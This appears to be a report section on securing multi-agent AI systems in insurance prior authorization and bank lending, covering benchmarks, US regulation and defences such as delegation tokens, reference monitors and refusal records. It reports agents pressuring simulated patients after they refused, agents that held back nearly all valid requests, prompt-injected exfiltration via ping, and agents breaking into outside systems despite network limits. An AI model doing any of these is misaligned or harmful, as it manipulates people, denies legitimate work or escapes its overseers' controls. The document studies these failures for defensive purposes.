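Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, tried to fix this by having a coding agent adapt another agent's model, instructions and software to the job, using 20 practice cases. They ran the same procedure three times and tested each result on 141 faulty records and 39 valid ones:

| Run | Faulty requests stopped for the right reason | Valid requests submitted |
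|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 18 of 39 |
| 2 | 74.5% | 37 of 39 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 2 of 39 |

The agents in all three runs stopped far more faulty requests than those in *Hard to Halt*. But the third agent held back nearly every valid request and did worst on the faulty ones. Its caution added little safety because it often failed to identify what was wrong. Even the second agent filled in only 10 of its 37 valid forms perfectly. A hospital that adapted an agent once and checked only whether it caught errors could end up with one that holds back almost every valid request.

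### When the insurer's agent answers the hospital's agent

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on longer administrative tasks in a simulator with 20 healthcare programs and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28% of the 75 tasks. One healthcare worker attempted 15 of the tasks and completed 13. Newer models may do better than those tested this spring.

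Insurers' agents did especially poorly when they should have held a case for more information. They handled these cases correctly in 0.6% to 11.1% of attempts, depending on the stage of review, compared with 7% to 56% when they should have approved the treatment. An agent could fail by wrongly denying treatment, approving too early, missing a required step or running out of time.

In another test, one GPT-5.5 agent prepared requests for a hospital and another reviewed them for the insurer. The hospital's agent had succeeded on 30.4% of these 23 tasks when working alone, but the pair succeeded on none.

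The fall is partly due to stricter scoring, which required both agents to get everything right. GPT-5.5 had passed 32% of the insurer's tasks when working alone. If the two agents' successes were independent, the pair would pass about 10% of the tasks (30.4% × 32%), and would pass none of 23 about one time in ten. But stricter scoring doesn't explain why 18 cases never got a final decision from the insurer's simulated medical director, or why neither agent requested a conversation between the two sides' doctors in any of the five cases that required one.

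More guidance didn't always help. When GPT-5.5 had only part of the handbook, it kept checking the hospital's requests and refused to submit them when uncertain. It submitted more readily and did modestly better when it had neither the operating rules nor the medical library. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each received 25 requests at once, neither submitted any. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at the same time.

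Some tasks involved inviting a simulated patient to join a care programme. In 337 failed attempts, the patient refused and the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient agreed. A log that recorded only the final answer would show that the patient agreed but omit the earlier refusal.

### A constructed case: a treatment for depression

In this hypothetical case, a 70-year-old retired bus driver has severe depression. Her psychiatrist requests transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to stimulate part of the brain. Her insurer runs a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans. The plan covers this treatment only after two antidepressants have failed.

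Real insurers use similar rules. According to *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), UnitedHealthcare requires documentation that two conventional drugs have failed before it approves a biologic.

The hospital's records show that the patient has tried two antidepressants without success. The insurer runs an orchestrator and a reviewing agent. The hospital runs a record-retrieval agent, which the orchestrator contacts through A2A.

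| Step | Message | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator asks for records | "Send the full psychiatric record since 2023" | It asks for far more than the coverage rule needs |
| The record-retrieval agent answers | `TASK_STATE_REJECTED`, "Psychotherapy notes require the patient's authorization" | It withholds the medication list along with the notes |
| The orchestrator fills in the review form | `failed_antidepressants: 0`, "No records received" | A refusal becomes a count of zero |
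| The reviewing agent recommends | "Fewer than two failed antidepressants. Deny." | A missing record becomes evidence against the patient |
| The insurer sends a letter | "Your records do not show that other treatments have failed" | Nobody outside learns that an agent refused |

In the bakery's case, the form listed reasons against the owners, so when a refusal was lost, the list was empty and the loan was wrongly approved. Here the form lists evidence in the patient's favour, so a lost refusal leads to a wrongful denial. Treating every missing answer as a "no" would have stopped the loan, but it harms this patient.

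The reviewing agent needs a third result besides "met" and "not met". Let *d* be the number of failed antidepressants in the records it has received:

- If *d* ≥ 2, the patient meets the rule.
- If *d* < 2 and the medication history is complete, she doesn't meet it.
- If *d* < 2 and the history is incomplete, the answer is unknown, and the agent may not recommend a denial.

After the rejection, the orchestrator could reasonably send one new task that respects the reason for the refusal by leaving out the therapy notes and asking only for the names, doses and dates of her antidepressants and how well they worked. If the hospital's agent refuses again, a person at the insurer should call the hospital that day instead of letting the orchestrator keep rewording the request.

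*Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* describes an older type of software, a rules-based program without AI, that flags missing items so that clinic staff can enter them. With a language model, missing information may instead change the recommendation. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, a model recommended one form of reconstruction far more often when the prompt included details of the tumour and the surgeon's expected outcome.

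Patients can appeal a denial, but an insurer shouldn't count on appeals to reveal its mistakes. According to *BABA-Bench*, people with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial.

### What HIPAA permits and requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American law on the privacy of medical records. Its Privacy Rule, at 45 CFR 164.506, allows a hospital to send records to an insurer for payment without the patient's authorization, and the definition of payment in section 164.501 includes prior authorization. The rule does not require the hospital to send them.

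Section 164.502(b) generally limits both requests and disclosures to the minimum necessary information. The orchestrator's demand for the full psychiatric record was hard to justify under this limit because the coverage rule concerned only two drugs.

Psychotherapy notes have stronger protection, and under section 164.508 a hospital usually needs the patient's written authorization to release them. The definition covers only notes that the therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record, and it excludes prescriptions and medication monitoring. The hospital's agent was right to withhold the notes, but it should not have withheld the list of antidepressants.

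HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information (section 164.312(b)), but it doesn't specify what each log entry must contain. A hospital that designed its log to catch improper access might not record an agent's refusal to share data, because no data left the hospital.

The Security Rule sets a six-year retention period for the documentation it requires, but doesn't clearly apply that period to every message between agents. If another company runs the record-retrieval agent and handles patient data for the hospital, the hospital also needs a contract that requires the company to protect the data.

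### Deadlines, reasons and medical review

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, shortened the deadlines for prior authorization decisions in its Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule, CMS-0057-F. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to make standard decisions within seven calendar days, down from 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. They must also give the provider a specific reason for a denial. These changes cover treatments such as magnetic stimulation but not drugs, which have separate deadlines.

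Logic argues that the shorter deadline leads to faster denials of incomplete requests. This is plausible, although Logic sells software for this work and benefits from the concern. Staff have six days to get the medication list if the orchestrator alerts them when the rejection arrives on the first day, but only hours if someone first notices it while preparing the letter on the seventh.

Under 42 CFR 422.568, the plan can take up to 14 more days if the patient asks for it, if it needs evidence from an out-of-network provider that could change a denial, or if extraordinary circumstances mean that a delay would be in the patient's interest. A refusal by an agent at an in-network hospital wouldn't ordinarily qualify, so the plan can't routinely use the extension to deal with problems in its software.

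Another rule, section 422.566(d), requires a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review a Medicare Advantage plan's decision to deny a treatment as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. In February 2024, CMS told plans that they may use AI to help make these decisions, but must base them on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations.

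Like the bakery's loan officer, the physician can catch the error only if her screen shows it. The screen should show "hospital's agent refused, medication history unknown", not "0 failed antidepressants". The reason given in the letter also matters, because a psychiatrist who reads "we did not receive the medication history" could resubmit the same afternoon, while "criteria not met" gives the psychiatrist little to correct.

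Most employers' health plans instead follow the Department of Labor's claims rule, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, which allows 15 days to decide a non-urgent request made before treatment. A plan that extends that period because information is missing must say what it needs and allow at least 45 days to provide it. This extension is closer to the "unknown" result that the reviewing agent lacked.

States have added their own limits, as the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* explains. California's SB 1120, for example, allows only licensed professionals, not software, to issue denials based on medical necessity. The advocacy group warns that federal AI policy threatens such laws. These laws would give the bus driver little help anyway, because federal standards override most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

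### When an agent counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several kinds of software, including software for administrative support of healthcare facilities. The insurer's reviewing agent decides about payment, not treatment, so it is probably not a device, even though the magnetic stimulator is one. The record-retrieval agent is probably not a device either, as long as it only finds and transfers data.

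The "AI doctor" from the collusion test would probably need FDA authorization if a company sold it for treating patients. The law excludes some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device, but only if the software advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, so it probably wouldn't cover a team of agents that prescribed blood-pressure drugs to patients. The maker might also need a new authorization after replacing the underlying model, unless the FDA had approved a plan for such changes in advance.

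## Defences, and what each one costs

Regulators mostly let banks and hospitals choose their own technical defences. Every defence costs money, causes delays or blocks legitimate work, so the bakery's bank can't simply switch them all on.

### Signed messages

An agent that receives a request needs to verify who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. TLS protects a message only within a single connection. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a signed envelope that protects the message across every hand-off. The paper also proposes mutual TLS, in which both agents prove their identity before either sends anything, and short-lived credentials for each task.

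A signature covers the exact bytes of a message. If a gateway reads a JSON message and writes it out again with different spacing or field order, the meaning stays the same but the signature no longer matches, so the receiving agent rejects a genuine message. Budzyn and colleagues therefore recommend a binary format with a fixed encoding.

The paper describes a design but doesn't measure its speed or the attacks it stops. Signatures that resist quantum computers take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type, and the envelope grows as each agent adds its own proof. The design also keeps identities on a shared ledger, so a revoked agent may still be able to open a connection until the ledger updates. A ledger could help a large group of companies that don't trust one another, but a bank with one screening supplier can exchange keys when it signs the contract.

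Signatures also don't help against a hijacked intake agent, which will sign the attacker's request with its genuine key.

### Tokens that name the original requester

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an "on-behalf-of" token identifies both the user who delegated the work and the agent doing it. The token therefore identifies the loan officer, which the orchestrator's login alone did not.

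For longer chains, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that such tokens don't natively represent the delegation chain, while Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that OAuth's token-exchange standard can list earlier agents in nested fields. Muruaga is right about the format. Both papers agree that the standard doesn't force each agent to pass on less authority than it received, which is the more serious gap.

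Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents a token that does. The person who starts the work signs an opening block with the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-offs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent and the purpose. If *Aᵢ* is the set of actions permitted after hand-off *i*, a valid token requires

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *Aₙ*.

The loan officer could authorise a sanctions search on two named owners and allow two hand-offs. The screening agent could pass the search to an identity-records agent, but neither agent could add permission to read the owners' credit files.

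Each hand-off adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a test with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The software rejected all 600 attack attempts, but Prakash designed both the tokens and the tests.

It will be harder to get every company in a chain to accept the same token. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the lack of a standard delegation-chain format blocks adoption by businesses. Companies also name their permissions differently. If the bank grants "screen" and its supplier's software grants "search", no program can tell whether "search" is narrower. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, covers delegation chains in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, under the entry on identity and privilege abuse (ASI03).

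Revocation needs care too, because several departments may share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that revokes a single link in the delegation graph. If the bank withdrew the loan department's access to the screening agent, the fraud department could keep using it under its own authorization.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

A token is useful only if a program other than the model checks it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. A separate program with fixed rules, called a "reference monitor", should check every action before it runs. Better models still help, but security shouldn't depend on them.

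Closing every route from an agent to the internet is difficult. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed human approval for many commands but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use `ping` to send out secret keys. The paper also analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' direct network access was restricted, but a shared service for downloading software could make outside requests for them. A bank that blocks its intake agent from the internet should check whether any tool the agent can use has internet access.

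In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't confine agents' authority by default. They built a broker that issues a narrower token at each hand-off and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared login could carry out all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could carry out only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

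Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they ran their test in a synthetic environment. The test also showed that the broker accepts an agent's stolen token if the attacker can present that agent's identity too.

Muruaga's system also takes into account what an agent has already done. For example, it can allow an agent to read confidential files or send outside email, but forbid it from doing both in one session. On AgentDojo, attempts to send data or money to an attacker succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it.

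Some legitimate work stopped as well. Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed users' tasks while attacks were present:

| AgentDojo tasks | No enforcement | Strict enforcement | With simulated human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

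Banking lost the most, at 18.8 percentage points under strict enforcement. That is a large loss for a bank to accept on every task, though it may be reasonable for payments alone.

The protection also depends on someone listing the right combinations. In another set of attacks, removing one forbidden pair from the list raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also evade the protection by spreading the steps over two sessions, because the system's memory of earlier actions covers only one. If the task is to change a scheduled payment, the system may miss a malicious change to that payment.

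### Checking what peers send

An agent can treat messages from its peers as information without treating them as authority. For example, the credit-analysis agent may use a turnover figure from the intake agent but does not follow an instruction in the same message to skip a check. In Muruaga's design, permission comes only from the signed record that the infrastructure keeps.

Shutting out all untrusted text would be too strict, because the intake agent can't process a bank statement without reading it. *ATrust* (2026) describes how the lost information leads to "over-defense". Its method first trusts only the user's request, then admits outside material that helps with that request. This is a sensible compromise, but an attacker's false turnover figure can also look relevant.

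Software can instead label data by its source and restrict where labelled data may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is difficult with language models because a model mixes all its input, so its output has to inherit every label. Once the bakery's statement has influenced the credit analysis, the analysis counts as untrusted, and so does the loan decision. The bank then needs controlled exceptions, such as accepting the turnover after a separate program has compared it with the statement.

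The "genealogy" layer in *From Spark to Fire* splits each message into small claims, links them to earlier ones and screens them for contradictions. It sends uncertain claims for further checking. When it blocks a false claim, it rolls the work back so that later agents don't build on that claim.

The paper tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with false claims planted in the agents' messages. In the comparison system, agents were prompted to reflect on their own work. A result counted as "safe" only if it was usable and free of the planted claim.

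| Method | Results free of the false claim | Safe results | Tokens per safe result | Time per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Genealogy layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Genealogy layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Genealogy layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The fast mode seems to offer the best trade-off, since the strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens for an average of five more safe results in every hundred. But the fast mode sometimes fell below its average. In LangGraph, when the false claim was presented as following company policy, it kept only 58.3% of results free of the claim. Detection without blocking was nearly useless, keeping only 3.1% of results free of it.

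The layer checks uncertain claims using GPT-4o-mini and a collection of facts that the researchers built. A bank would have no such collection for a new customer's turnover, so the checker would have to check the figure against the bank statement.

Independent checks need fewer resources when they cover one specific property. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested "semantic validators", which check whether an answer makes sense as well as whether its format is correct. The validators caught 81% of errors that had passed a format check and added 80 to 150 milliseconds of delay. The rule that both owners' names must have been checked is a simple semantic validator. A second model could look for less predictable errors, but an attacker might fool both models, so the bank shouldn't rely on the second model to authorise payments.

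### A standard record for refusals

None of these checks helps if the next agent loses the refusal. Banks and their suppliers could use a common record, such as this one for the screening agent's mistaken refusal:

```json
{
  "task_id": "task-71",
  "refused_by": {
    "agent": "Sanctions Screening Agent",
    "layer": "model classifier"
  },
  "rule": "general_harms",
  "reason": "Search for former names blocked",
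  "not_done": ["screen owner 1", "screen owner 2"],
  "already_done": [],
  "final": false,
  "retry_allowed": false,
  "review_by": "compliance officer",
  "notify": ["orchestrator", "decision agent", "loan officer"],
  "deadline": "2026-10-08T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The `refused_by` field identifies both the agent and the part of the system that refused. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), which tests a system that limits agents to the permissions in a task "ticket", shows why both matter. Its log recorded the same raw reason whether the surrounding program had never granted a permission or the ticket had left it out, so the researchers had to work out the cause of each refusal afterwards. Of 1,473 refusals, 798 were for requests outside the program's permissions and 675 came from rules in the ticket. An administrator would fix these two kinds of refusal in different places.

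The `already_done` field covers refusals that arrive partway through a task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around an agent's model, advises telling the model which tool calls ran before the refusal. The program should not run any of the refused reply's remaining calls and must never display the reply as an answer. Naming the true reason is harder. The researchers' own software had reported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again.

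In this record, `final` means that the refusal stands and no review is pending. `retry_allowed` controls whether software may resend the request without a person's decision, and should default to false. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, follows this rule. It automatically retries temporary errors but never refusals or failed logins. After a refusal, the compliance officer can authorise a new attempt, perhaps with a clearer explanation of why the bank needs the former names.

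Another agent must not override the refusal, even if it seems mistaken. The orchestrator has less information about the rule and a strong push to finish the loan. Letting any agent override it would also give an attacker more targets. If an attacker has a 2% chance of hijacking each of the other four agents independently, the chance of controlling at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%.

The orchestrator may still add evidence or ask the reviewer to hurry. Only the person responsible for the rule should be able to close the record, and ordinary code should copy the record unchanged to each later agent. If a model has refused in prose and no rule is known, the `rule` field should be set to "unknown" rather than filled with a guess.

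A2A messages can already carry structured data, so the bank and the screening company could agree on this record without waiting for a new version of the protocol. But the record needs restricted fields, so that the loan agents see only a neutral status when a refusal concerns a suspicious-activity report.

The main drawback is delay, because every over-refusal now waits for a person. A hijacked agent can also produce false refusals with valid signatures. The deadline limits the harm only if somebody is available to meet it.

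### Keeping the system running

Waits add up along a chain of calls, so a task can still run too long even if each call has a time limit. *EffGen* passes one overall deadline through all the calls, so an agent can see how much time remains. If the sanctions check has an hour and the screening agent has used 50 minutes, the identity-records agent should get at most ten minutes.

If agents at each of four levels try a failed call three times, the retries multiply and the last service receives up to 3⁴ = 81 calls for one request. The bank should therefore let only one level retry. Paul and Nandy describe a tool that kept returning a malformed response, causing an endless retry loop that cost 2,400 dollars in a weekend.

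A limit on delegation depth also controls growth in the number of agents. If every agent passes work to three others, a limit of two hand-offs allows at most 13 agents, including the one at the top, while a limit of four allows 121. Too low a limit blocks legitimate subcontracting, so the bank should ask the screening company how many hand-offs it needs.

A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing component. In Paul and Nandy's test system, it stopped calls after five failures in 30 seconds and returned a fallback response for the next 30 seconds. With the breaker, a failure spread to an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. The breaker added under two milliseconds of delay in normal use, but once it stopped calls, the component stayed unavailable for the full 30 seconds, even if it recovered sooner.

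The fallback response must read "not screened", because an empty list of matches would cause another false clearance like the bakery's. The breaker also shouldn't count policy refusals as failures. Otherwise someone could cut off screening for every applicant by submitting five forbidden requests.

Giving each component its own memory, connections and request limits keeps one overloaded component from using up the resources the others need. When Paul and Nandy did this, a fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78%, but peak memory use rose by 18%. All these results come from one six-component system, so they show that the methods can work but not how well they would work in a bank.

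The same idea applies to guardrails, which an attacker can force into very long analyses. The guardrail for payments should have its own servers and not share a queue with the one that reads uploaded documents. Some of the servers' capacity will go unused on an ordinary day.

The bank also has to choose what happens when a guardrail gives no answer. Let *q* be the chance that the unchecked action is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful action through and *D* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing closed has the lower expected cost when

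*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

The threshold is about 0.25% for an 80,000-dollar payment whose delay would cost 200 dollars, and 20% for opening another page of a document, where *H* is 20 dollars and *D* is 5. An attacker who can cause timeouts can make *q* close to 1 for the actions that matter, so the bank should fail open only where it could accept the harm.

Muruaga's system also fails closed if it can't reach the audit log store. This guarantees a record of each payment, but an outage there would stop the bakery's loan.

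### Human review and fatigue

Sending every doubtful case to a person takes up limited staff time, though it seems safer than either default. If a series of 12 checks wrongly stops about 11% of legitimate applications, a bank that receives 2,000 legitimate applications a day has more than 220 of them to review. At three minutes each, the reviews take more than eleven hours of staff time a day.

Budzyn and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people approve agents' requests without properly reading them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites a related warning from OWASP that people tend to trust agents' confident answers. For example, a tired loan officer who reads "No sanctions match. Recommend approval." has little reason to check further.

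In Muruaga's banking tasks, simulated approval recovered nearly half of the success lost to strict enforcement. But real reviewers would take time and sometimes make mistakes.

A bank should therefore reserve human review for actions that are hard to reverse and refusals that could harm a customer. The screen should show the missing check and the original document before the agents' recommendation. The bank can measure fatigue by occasionally adding test applications with known faults. If officers miss more of these faults late in the day, the bank needs fewer alerts or more officers.

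### The defences in the bakery loan

The last column gives the default when a check or an agent doesn't answer.

| Point in the loan | Defence | Cost | Remaining gap | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent reads the bank statement | Treat its text as data and give the agent no payment tools | The agent may ignore useful instructions | A plausible false figure | Read on, but mark the result unchecked |
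| Turnover goes to the credit-analysis agent | Compare the figure with the original page | A second reading | An inflated statement | Hold the credit analysis |
| Orchestrator requests screening | Signed request and a token limited to the two owners | The supplier must support both | The supplier can misuse the names | Try once more, then alert a person |
| Screening agent refuses | Pass on the refusal record unchanged | Delay and the compliance officer's time | A hijacked agent can refuse falsely | Treat the owners as unscreened |
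| Loan officer decides | Show open refusals and source documents | Several minutes per case | Fatigue and misplaced trust | Don't approve |
| Bank releases the money | Check the amount, account and approval outside the model | Legitimate payments can stop | A bad loan that someone properly approved | Block the payment |

A small bank could start with the defences in the last two rows, which protect the decision and the money even if an earlier agent has failed. The refusal record should come next because it needs few resources and gives the officer information she can't get elsewhere.

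### A test plan

The bank should test these defences on a copy of the system with invented customers and no access to real money. Testers first run a set of valid and faulty applications without any interference. They then repeat the same applications with one fault at a time:

| Test | What the testers inject | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Drop, delay or cut short a request, a tool result and a final hand-off | No approval without complete screening, and a person gets the case before the deadline |
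| False refusals | Make the screening agent refuse valid requests with a classifier marker, in prose and with an empty answer | The record reaches the loan officer unchanged, and no agent overrides it |
| Compromised peer | Make the intake agent request another customer's file, a payment to a new account and the closure of a refusal | None of the actions runs, and the log identifies the intake agent |

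Testers should pay special attention to messages that are cut short. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate warning, but the share rose to 76.2% when only part of a message arrived. Testers should also confirm that each fault reached its target, since a run that ended before the fault arrived would otherwise look like a successful defence.

Upgrading the model may not fix what the test finds. In the same study, switching to an arrangement that gave agents another route to the evidence recovered 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that tool faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A 120-billion-parameter model tolerated the faults no better than a 20-billion-parameter one, and the software around the model made more difference.

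For false refusals, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing replies with and without tool calls. It also recommends repeating a content-filter block five or six times, because a system may handle one refusal correctly but give up or start rewording the request after several.

The compromised-peer test should check permissions even when the model would have refused the harmful tool call. Muruaga did this by inserting that call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Testers should also split an attack across two sessions and try a stolen token together with the agent's stolen identity, because both methods can get past the defences described above.

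The bank can trace each result with the approach in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), which records the injected fault in the same log entry as the message or model call it affects.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) summarises OWASP's threat model as covering six areas: reasoning, memory, tools, identity, human management and coordination between agents. The three tests don't cover memory, so the bank should also plant a false "identity confirmed" entry in the shared notebook and check whether the decision agent relies on it.

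The number of runs also matters. If *n* independent runs produce no unsafe approval, the 95% upper limit on the true rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate near 10%, while 300 lower the limit to about 1%. That limit applies only to the faults the testers injected, and a determined attacker will look for others. Because a system that refused every loan would pass all three tests, the bank should also count how many valid applications still finish.
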